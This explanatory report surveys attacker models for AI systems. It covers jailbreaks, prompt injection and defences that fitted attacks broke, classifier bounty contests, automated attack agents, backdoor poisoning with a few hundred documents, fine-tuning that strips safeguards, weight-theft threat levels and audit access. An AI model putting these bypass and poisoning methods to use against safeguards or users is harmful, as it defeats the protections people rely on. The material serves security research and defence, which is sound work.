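Much less is known about auditors who have the parameters. None of the open-system results in the table covers a deep network trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that such a result holds for arbitrary training procedures, and describe their own constructions as purely theoretical. Nobody has proved that current auditing methods must miss a backdoor in such a network, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that they would find one.

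The proofs also describe what happens as problems grow, but they don't establish how large a model must be before detection becomes impractical. They depend on the lattice problems being hard to solve. A fast algorithm for these problems would break the encryption schemes that rely on them, but it might also give the bank's auditor a way to detect the backdoor.

The theorem on prompt filters shows that there is a model for which filtering fails, but it doesn't show that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. Barak and colleagues' proof that obfuscation is impossible in general likewise shows that some programs can't be obfuscated, which left room for obfuscating others, such as login programs. Similarly, a filter might work well for a particular language model even though no method of building filters works for all of them.

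Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses have often turned into real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people considered an unlikely special case until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on web servers is a closer precedent, because many practitioners had dismissed chosen-ciphertext attackers as theoretical until then. These cases are a good reason not to treat a fast filter as a guarantee. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe, because whether a filter fails depends on what the particular model can do with prompts the filter can't interpret.

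## Language models: from the prompt to the weights, from 2022

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could send a language model any text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and users soon found prompts that got answers anyway. Such a prompt, known as a jailbreak, is a form of evasion. But the perturbation budget, which defines the attacker in most research on images, doesn't work for text.

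### Text has no agreed distance

An attacker of image classifiers starts from a photograph and may change each colour value slightly, but a jailbreaker has no original to stay close to. Even when there is an original, the number of changed characters doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "Do not pay this invoice" removes three letters and reverses the meaning, while translating the sentence into Dutch changes nearly every letter and preserves it. The attacker also can't change a token slightly, as one can darken a pixel, and has to replace it with another token.

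Success is also harder to recognise. A slightly altered photograph keeps its correct label, but somebody has to judge whether the answer to a jailbreak is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had language models write a list of points for each forbidden question and count how many of them an answer met. An answer counted as harmful, and the attack as successful, if it met at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer.

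Automatic graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public contest in which a language model grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for one question. Running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results.

With no distance to measure, researchers usually count the attacker's queries, hours or money. They look mainly for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get answers to many forbidden questions, because an attacker who has one needn't start a new search for each question. Definitions of "universal" vary. Anthropic's contest required detailed answers to all eight of its questions, while *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) accepts a strategy that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in one area of harm.

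### Five kinds of access

Attackers of language models differ mainly in which text they control and whether they can change the model. Fine-tuning, in the fourth row of the table, means training a finished model further on new examples. A language model's parameters are usually called its weights.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| User | The prompt | Queries, time and the provider's monitoring |
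| Outsider | A web page, email or file that the model reads | Often no view of the model's answers |
| Contributor of training data | Some of the documents used in training | The number of documents |
| Fine-tuning customer | Examples for further training | The provider's screening of those examples |
| Holder of open weights | Everything in their own copy | Computing time, data and skill |

The rows are ordered only roughly from weak to strong. Someone who has the weights can do everything that a user or a fine-tuning customer can do, but only to their own copy. Someone who plants training documents may never query the model, yet can affect everyone who uses it.

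In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it takes for an ordinary user to break four leading models. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in over 100 million ways, and the team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
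|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

A model with zero successful attacks in 1,000 random trials may still have many working jailbreaks. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 jailbreaks, and 1,000 random trials would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that revises an attack after seeing the target's response, so their attacker is not adaptive in the cryptographic sense. They present the test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure. The failures are more informative, because a malicious user blocked by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model, so the easiest model to break matters more than the average.

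### Instructions from strangers

A language model that works as an assistant reads emails, files and web pages that its user did not write. The model receives this text as tokens alongside the user's request, and it may follow instructions that a stranger put there, an attack called prompt injection. The spammer in earlier sections wanted only to get a message delivered. If an assistant with access to the mailbox reads that message, the spammer might be able to make the assistant forward private mail.

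A jailbreak works against the developer's rules, while an injected instruction works against the user. By October 2025, many published defences against both attacks had reported attack success rates near zero. That month, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The designers had mostly tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or with general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

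Nasr and colleagues considered three kinds of access:

- In the open-system setting, the attacker has the parameters, sees the model's internal states and can compute gradients.
- In the first black-box setting, the attacker sends inputs and receives scores for the possible outputs.
- In the second black-box setting, the attacker receives only the generated text.

In every setting the attacker had plenty of computing power. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, and they counted it as a failure if a cluster of processors could overcome it in a day.

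For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. One method followed gradients, which they found still unreliable for text. A second trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success, and a third repeatedly varied the most promising attempts. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand because automatic graders can also be fooled.

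| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of fitted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to be trusted | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text found by optimisation | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
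| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | – | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector | – | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model still performs a secret test task | Near 0 | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | – | 76% to 95% |

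The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they do show that the earlier figures were poor evidence of security. On one benchmark, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching seemed to stop 99% of attacks, but a search tailored to each defence then succeeded more than 95% of the time. Image defences had failed in the same way in 2018 and 2020.

The MELON defence relies on a hidden prompt for its second run. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the defence existed. An attacker who knew the full design succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have stopped about one attack in five.

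Part of the jump from 1% to 95% probably comes from repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The search could revise its text and try again, while a fixed attack gets only one attempt. The two figures therefore reflect different numbers of attempts as well as different methods, and neither measures the risk to an owner who can block a sender after ten failures.

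The attack on the detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone who plants text on a web page would rarely see. The contest results partly address this objection, because participants often had little information or feedback but still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them, but this comparison favours the participants, since a scenario counted if any one of several hundred people solved it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

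### Limiting what the text can do

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025. Unlike any of the twelve defences, it limits what happens after the model has been fooled. It turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, before the assistant reads any untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how a layer outside the model then checks each use of a tool, such as sending an email, against rules about where the data came from.

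Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the sales figures from yesterday's message. The plan is to find the message, extract the figures and send them to Bob. A sentence hidden in the message may lead the model to extract the wrong figures, but it can't add a step that forwards the mailbox. If the message also supplies a new address for Bob, a rule can forbid sending private data to an address taken from the message.

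CaMeL assumes that the attacker is an outsider who controls some of the text the model reads, but not the user's request, the rules or the program that enforces them. The defence doesn't depend on the wording of the attacker's text, so it needs neither a measure of distance between texts nor a list of known attacks. In this respect it is closer to a cryptographic definition than a detector is. CaMeL doesn't protect against a user who wants a forbidden answer, and an outsider can still make the assistant give its user a false summary.

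The enforcing program also has weaknesses. Plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that Python's flexible data types and error handling make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. For example, whether a step fails may reveal something about the data it processed, as the padding errors did in Bleichenbacher's attack. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets the assistant email anyone provides very little protection.

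### Classifiers around the model

CaMeL can block an action, but a jailbreaker usually wants the text of the answer. Anthropic therefore put classifiers around its models to screen prompts and answers. It trained them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

A bounty programme offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaking a prototype. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak for all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A lighter version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%.

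In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations over about 3,700 hours. For five days no one got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Then four participants did, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic names two advantages these participants had over a real attacker. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. However, a real attacker may have longer than a week.

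Later tests found attacks that exploited the use of two separate classifiers, one that saw only the prompt and one that saw only the answer. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, so a successful jailbreaker may get help only as good as a much weaker model's. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

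| System | Queries by testers | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The second system appears twice as safe as the first, but the numbers are small. If both had the same underlying break rate, a split at least this favourable to the second would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

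The final system adds a linear probe, which has the same form as the two-feature spam filter but uses the language model's internal numbers as features. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. The theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover this design because the probe uses the guarded model's own calculations.

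In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These are good results against people who send prompts to try to earn a bounty. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in the table's last row, using automated tools and much effort. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

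Classifiers may also work better for some kinds of harm than for others. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, notes that Google DeepMind reached much the same layered design against cyberattacks. Existing jailbreaks still got past every version more than 1% of the time.

An attacker could avoid the classifiers by stealing the login of a customer who is exempt from them. Anthropic says it lets some vetted customers use models without these restrictions, and that it pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials. The adversary model that the bounties tested did not include this kind of attacker.

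### AI systems that devise the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, and people still outperformed the search program in the 2025 contest. AI systems changed this during 2026.

*Claudini* (March 2026) used AI agents to write new attack algorithms for an attacker who has the model's parameters. The agents received a collection of attack programs with their past results, and a fixed computing budget. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens content, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of questions the agents had not seen, while none of the more than 30 existing methods exceeded 50%. Algorithms that the agents developed on unrelated models also worked for prompt injection against a large version of MetaSecAlign.

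*AutoRISE* (2026) compared agents with different amounts of freedom. An agent that could only adjust an attack's settings did worst, one that could choose from a library of strategies did better, and one that could rewrite the whole attack program did best. The paper concludes that defenders should assume attackers will change their methods as well as their prompts. The comparison targeted only GPT-4.1, so the size of the advantage against better-guarded models is unknown.

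Anthropic then built an automated attacker, Anvil, to test its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that in October 2026 Anvil matched or beat the best human bounty entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers for biological weapons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, gives results from two more areas.

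| Test | Human experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons classifiers, 24 combinations | Best bounty entries | Better in 23, equal in 1 |
| Cyberattack tasks, 24 combinations | 11 reported breaks in the 22 tried | All 24, each in 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | After 435 requests |

Anthropic rejected nine of the experts' eleven breaks on the cyberattack tasks because a less guarded model had helped to write or run the attack code, and its rules required the guarded model to carry out every step. That requirement makes sense for measuring the safeguards, but a criminal has no reason to follow it, so the experts may have been closer to real attackers here than Anvil was. Their use of a second model resembles the query sharing among Duddu and colleagues' colluding attackers.

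Anvil has privileges that an outside attacker may lack. It runs on a version of Claude without safeguards. When the researchers switched the safeguards on, these blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider would therefore need another capable model that would carry out the attack. Anvil also has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which its predecessor lacked. An attacker who only learns whether a request got through is like a label-only attacker on an image classifier, and would probably need more requests.

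These tests measure a defence by how much work it adds for the attacker. Without safeguards, most of the cyberattack tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages. With safeguards, they took 1,000 to 10,000, and the cost rose by a factor of up to 28. This is a tiny margin by the standards of cryptography, where adding five bits to a key multiplies a codebreaker's work by 32. But a codebreaker can try keys in private, while each of these messages passes through the provider's servers. If the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account, even a modest increase in cost can become a real obstacle, unless the attacker has many accounts.

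Human testers still find attack strategies that Anvil misses. 智东西 reports that Anthropic sorted the biological attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both found 30 of these, only people found 18, and only Anvil found 6.

### A budget of 250 documents

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, some of which outsiders can edit. According to an earlier estimate, an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. Poisoning studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 poisoned documents of typical length.

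Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish.

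One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

This attacker's budget is therefore better stated as a number of documents than as a percentage of the training data. If the number needed stays the same as models and their training sets grow, poisoning gets easier, because there are more places to plant the documents. A percentage would imply that poisoning gets harder, because the attacker would have to plant more of them.

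Kearns and Li's theorem relates the attacker's share of the training examples to the overall error rate, but a backdoor hardly changes that rate because its trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text. For the same reason, training on clean documents has little effect on how the model responds to the trigger, which may explain why adding millions more of them weakens the attack so little.

In further experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. The same was true when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

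It is less clear how much this attacker could achieve in practice. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training text survive realistic safety training. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish might need more documents. Unlike in evasion, the defender has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker must commit to the documents before the developer can inspect the data and the trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such an inspection can fail when a dishonest developer controls the whole training process, but a person who edits web pages has much less control.

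### Fine-tuning and open weights

Several companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains and hosts the resulting model. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress a model's refusals, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards. A customer may therefore weaken the safeguards by accident, a case that adversary models based on malicious intent do not cover.

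The company can screen the examples before training. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service did so in 2025, while Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening works only if the harmful data looks harmful. *TamperBench* describes attacks that get around it, for example by mixing a small proportion of harmful examples into ordinary ones. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A safety test that didn't include the trigger would miss such a backdoor.

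When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine, without classifiers, query limits or an account that can be closed. They can also fine-tune the model or alter its internal calculations directly. A company can update its classifiers when someone breaks them, but it can't recall published weights. *TamperBench* observes that developers often test only the original model, which measures safety against people who prompt the model but not against people who can modify it.

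Some researchers have tried to train models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* calls this an unsolved problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks can break these defences, so they seem to be failing as earlier defences for images and prompts did.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. A model that refuses to answer can still have the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtered models against fine-tuning meant to teach them dangerous biology. The models appeared to withstand more fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models, data and training settings. It measures the attacker's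 budget by the amount of fine-tuning.

Filtering documents out of a model's training data does not stop an attacker who already has them, because the attacker can fine-tune the model on them or paste them into the prompt. Filtering therefore assumes an attacker who has plenty of computing power but lacks the information. It also works only for knowledge the model doesn't need. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses from a general assistant's training data, but the skills needed to attack software are largely the same as those needed to write and repair it.

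## Which attacker laboratories, evaluators and regulators assume, 2024–2026

Between 2024 and 2026, standards bodies, lawmakers and AI companies wrote assumptions about attackers into official documents. Most of these contain only part of an adversary model. Some list what an attacker might want or alter but omit the attacker's budget, while others grade attackers by budget.

### Attackers in standards and law

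*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy in this period, covers attackers' goals, knowledge and access. For systems that generate text or images, it lists four things an attacker may be able to do: alter training data, send queries, alter the documents and web pages the model reads, and alter the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it. It also adds misuse as a fourth goal, alongside violating integrity, availability and privacy. Misuse means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, as a jailbreaker does.

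The taxonomy does not grade attackers by budget, so a spammer who can make 20 queries belongs to the same class as one who can make 20 million. Vassilev and colleagues warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get past limits on queries, but they don't say what resources that takes. They call black-box attacks the most practical, which fits Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners. They recommend studying white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. They leave break-ins at the company that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity. The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept.

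The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding but even less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

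Article 15 requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but does not specify the attacker's knowledge or resources. A provider might test a loan classifier against an attacker with a hundred queries, and a regulator might object that a real attacker would have a million. The wording would not settle that dispute. It is also unclear whether an applicant who words an application to mislead the classifier is an unauthorised third party, since applicants are entitled to apply. The mention of adversarial examples suggests that lawmakers meant to include such applicants.

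The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must choose and state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. A model is exempt from this security requirement if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The code also requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the company releases the model.

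| Document | Attacker's goal | Knowledge and access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Violate integrity, availability or privacy, or enable misuse | Black-box to white-box, with a list of things the attacker can alter | Not graded |
| AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Alter a high-risk system's use, outputs or performance | "Unauthorised third parties" | Not stated |
| Code of practice (2025) | Steal the model or get past its safeguards | Outsiders and insiders | The company decides, within a minimum |
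| RAND report (2024) | Steal the model's weights | Some attackers start with inside access | Five levels |

### Five levels of thief

The last row refers to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. The report examines what is needed to keep a model's weights from being stolen. It identifies 38 methods of theft, from bribing staff to rebuilding the model from its answers, and describes five levels of attacker, which differ mainly in how many people and how much time and money they have.

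| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

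Each level of attacker has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to the third level, but this is uncertain because the levels depend on estimates of which attackers could carry out which of the 38 methods. The largest attacker budget in the table is a million times the smallest. If the attacker were only trying keys, a cryptographer could offset that difference by adding twenty bits to the key, but there is no comparably easy way to protect a company's staff, buildings and computers.

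*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for the top level, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. This level is especially hard to design for because designers can't test against methods they have never seen. Cryptographers deal with unknown methods by proving results about every attacker within a given limit on resources, but no such proof exists for a data centre. The standard therefore aims only for security that "could plausibly thwart" these attackers.

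Companies say little about which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this is not publicly stated anywhere and gives a personal estimate. The companies' published aims are clearer, and in 2025 the main ones were close to SL3. In May 2025, Anthropic said its new ASL-3 protections should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not state agencies that single out the company. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, though this recommendation is not a claim that the company already meets those levels.

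Anthropic also excluded employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's third-level attacker may be such an employee, so in this respect Anthropic claimed less protection than SL3 requires.

Model weights are a large file, so stealing them is slow if the company limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy. The ideas behind a model are harder to contain, because a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels of attacker to these ideas and counts 44 ways to steal them.

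All five levels describe attackers by what human effort and money could achieve in 2024. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. If so, attackers with a first-level budget will be able to do what used to require a second- or third-level budget, and a company could become less secure without changing anything.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

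The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. That April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The new range, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in.

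The AI Security Institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the network "threat-modelled", so its designers worked from an adversary model of their own.

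| Model | Runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

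Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. How far the result applies to other networks depends on the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones: OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

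The test ran with the safeguards off, so it measured what the model can do for someone who has already removed or bypassed them, not what a customer could get from the public version. OpenAI reports that in its own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who kept rephrasing one request to Astra would have a 90% chance of getting an answer within 26 tries. But a break-in takes many requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the refusal rate can't be converted into a success rate on Zero Energy.

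An attacker with open weights doesn't face those safeguards. UK AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in its internal tests, and later measured smaller gaps. It cautions that these measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If the 6-to-10-month gap held, models that anyone can download would reach this level during 2027.

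The lack of defenders also favoured the attacker. The median run lasted over 15 hours, long enough that a security team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. The runs don't show how often that would happen, or whether the models could work more stealthily if they had to. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* had already recommended including active defenders in tests, because models may soon solve every range that lacks them.

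The head start changed the adversary model by giving the attacker more access than the institute intended, so the runs don't establish how reliably the models would succeed from the intended starting point. Real attackers sometimes have a similar advantage, perhaps because an organisation only partly repaired its systems after an earlier break-in. In RAND's own tests, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made against the same target.

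When conditions favour the attacker, a failure is more informative than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so with the same head start it would probably also fail if the same network had defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's success does not show that it would succeed under harder conditions.

The institute says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results are good evidence for the second ability, but they can't establish the first because they come from a single simulated company.

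A median run by either Astra model fits within the several days and $1,000 that RAND's scale gives an amateur attacker. Zero Energy was supposed to withstand much stronger attackers. The amateur would still need a model without safeguards, some initial access and an unmonitored network. For anyone who has these, money is no longer much of an obstacle, so a security plan based on the attacker's budget needs revising.

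### How much an auditor needs to see

The public could not have run this test, because it has no access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. An evaluator with ordinary customer access would mostly have learned how often the model refuses. An evaluator's access therefore limits which attackers the evaluation can represent.

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries to a model will miss too much, because they see only a sample of its behaviour and can't tell how it would act on inputs they didn't try. Auditors who have the parameters can search for failures directly, examine the model's internal calculations, and fine-tune it to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. The paper also calls for auditors to get documents, code, training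 data and the company's own test results, which it terms outside-the-box access.

The spam filter illustrates the first part of this argument, since random trials usually miss the escape that a tester with the weights can calculate directly. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof about undetectable backdoors strengthens the case by showing that a dishonest developer can defeat any efficient auditor limited to queries. The case for giving auditors gradients is weaker for language models, because Nasr and colleagues still found gradient attacks on text unreliable in 2025. The need to test fine-tuning is a better reason to give auditors more than query access, because an auditor who can't fine-tune an open-weight model hasn't tested it against an obvious kind of attacker.

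Companies have three main objections to deeper audits. The audits cost more, because the company has to build special interfaces and the auditors need computing power and rare skills. They also expose trade secrets. Finally, they raise the risk that the weights leak, since every extra copy and every person given access is another target for a thief. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping fewer copies and letting fewer people reach them, which seems to conflict directly with what Casper and colleagues want.

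Much of the conflict disappears if the auditor doesn't receive the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could send their programs to the company, which would run them on the model and return only the results. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, under confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors sign. However, the results can also reveal weights. Ordinary customers' queries were enough to recover one layer of OpenAI's smaller models, and an auditor who chooses the program could make it output the weights.

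One remedy, based on cryptographic leakage models, is to limit how much data an auditor can take away. If a model's weights fill a terabyte, an auditor limited to 100 megabytes can copy at most 0.01% of them. This largely answers the objection about theft of the weights, but not the one about trade secrets, because a valuable idea may fit on one page. It also doesn't answer the objection about cost, which is most serious for small developers.

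The EU code of practice asks signatories to give some independent evaluators an intermediate form of access, which includes free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and to the text of its reasoning, where that exists. The AI Security Institute had similar access for Zero Energy. Evaluators can still only query the model, so this access would not help an auditor find a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

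A dispute over parameters can also distract from other evidence that a company controls. Suppose a company reports that its models pose little risk because it monitors them closely, but leaves out several cases in which the monitoring missed something. An auditor who had every parameter but didn't know about those cases could trust the monitoring too much, just as an ordinary reader could.

To correct the mistake, the auditor needs outside-the-box access, which Charnock and colleagues call information about the system, as opposed to access to the model. An adversary model for audits has to allow for a company that shows its auditors only favourable evidence.

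A law could place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, where they could examine sensitive material without taking copies away. If the law also let evaluators choose which records to inspect, a laboratory would find it harder to control what evidence they see.

Resident evaluators would be insiders, whom RAND places at its third level of attacker. A laboratory would have good reason to vet them, log what they open and restrict what they take off the premises. It could also use these controls to keep unfavourable evidence from them, so a law of this kind would have to specify who may refuse an evaluator's request and who hears appeals.
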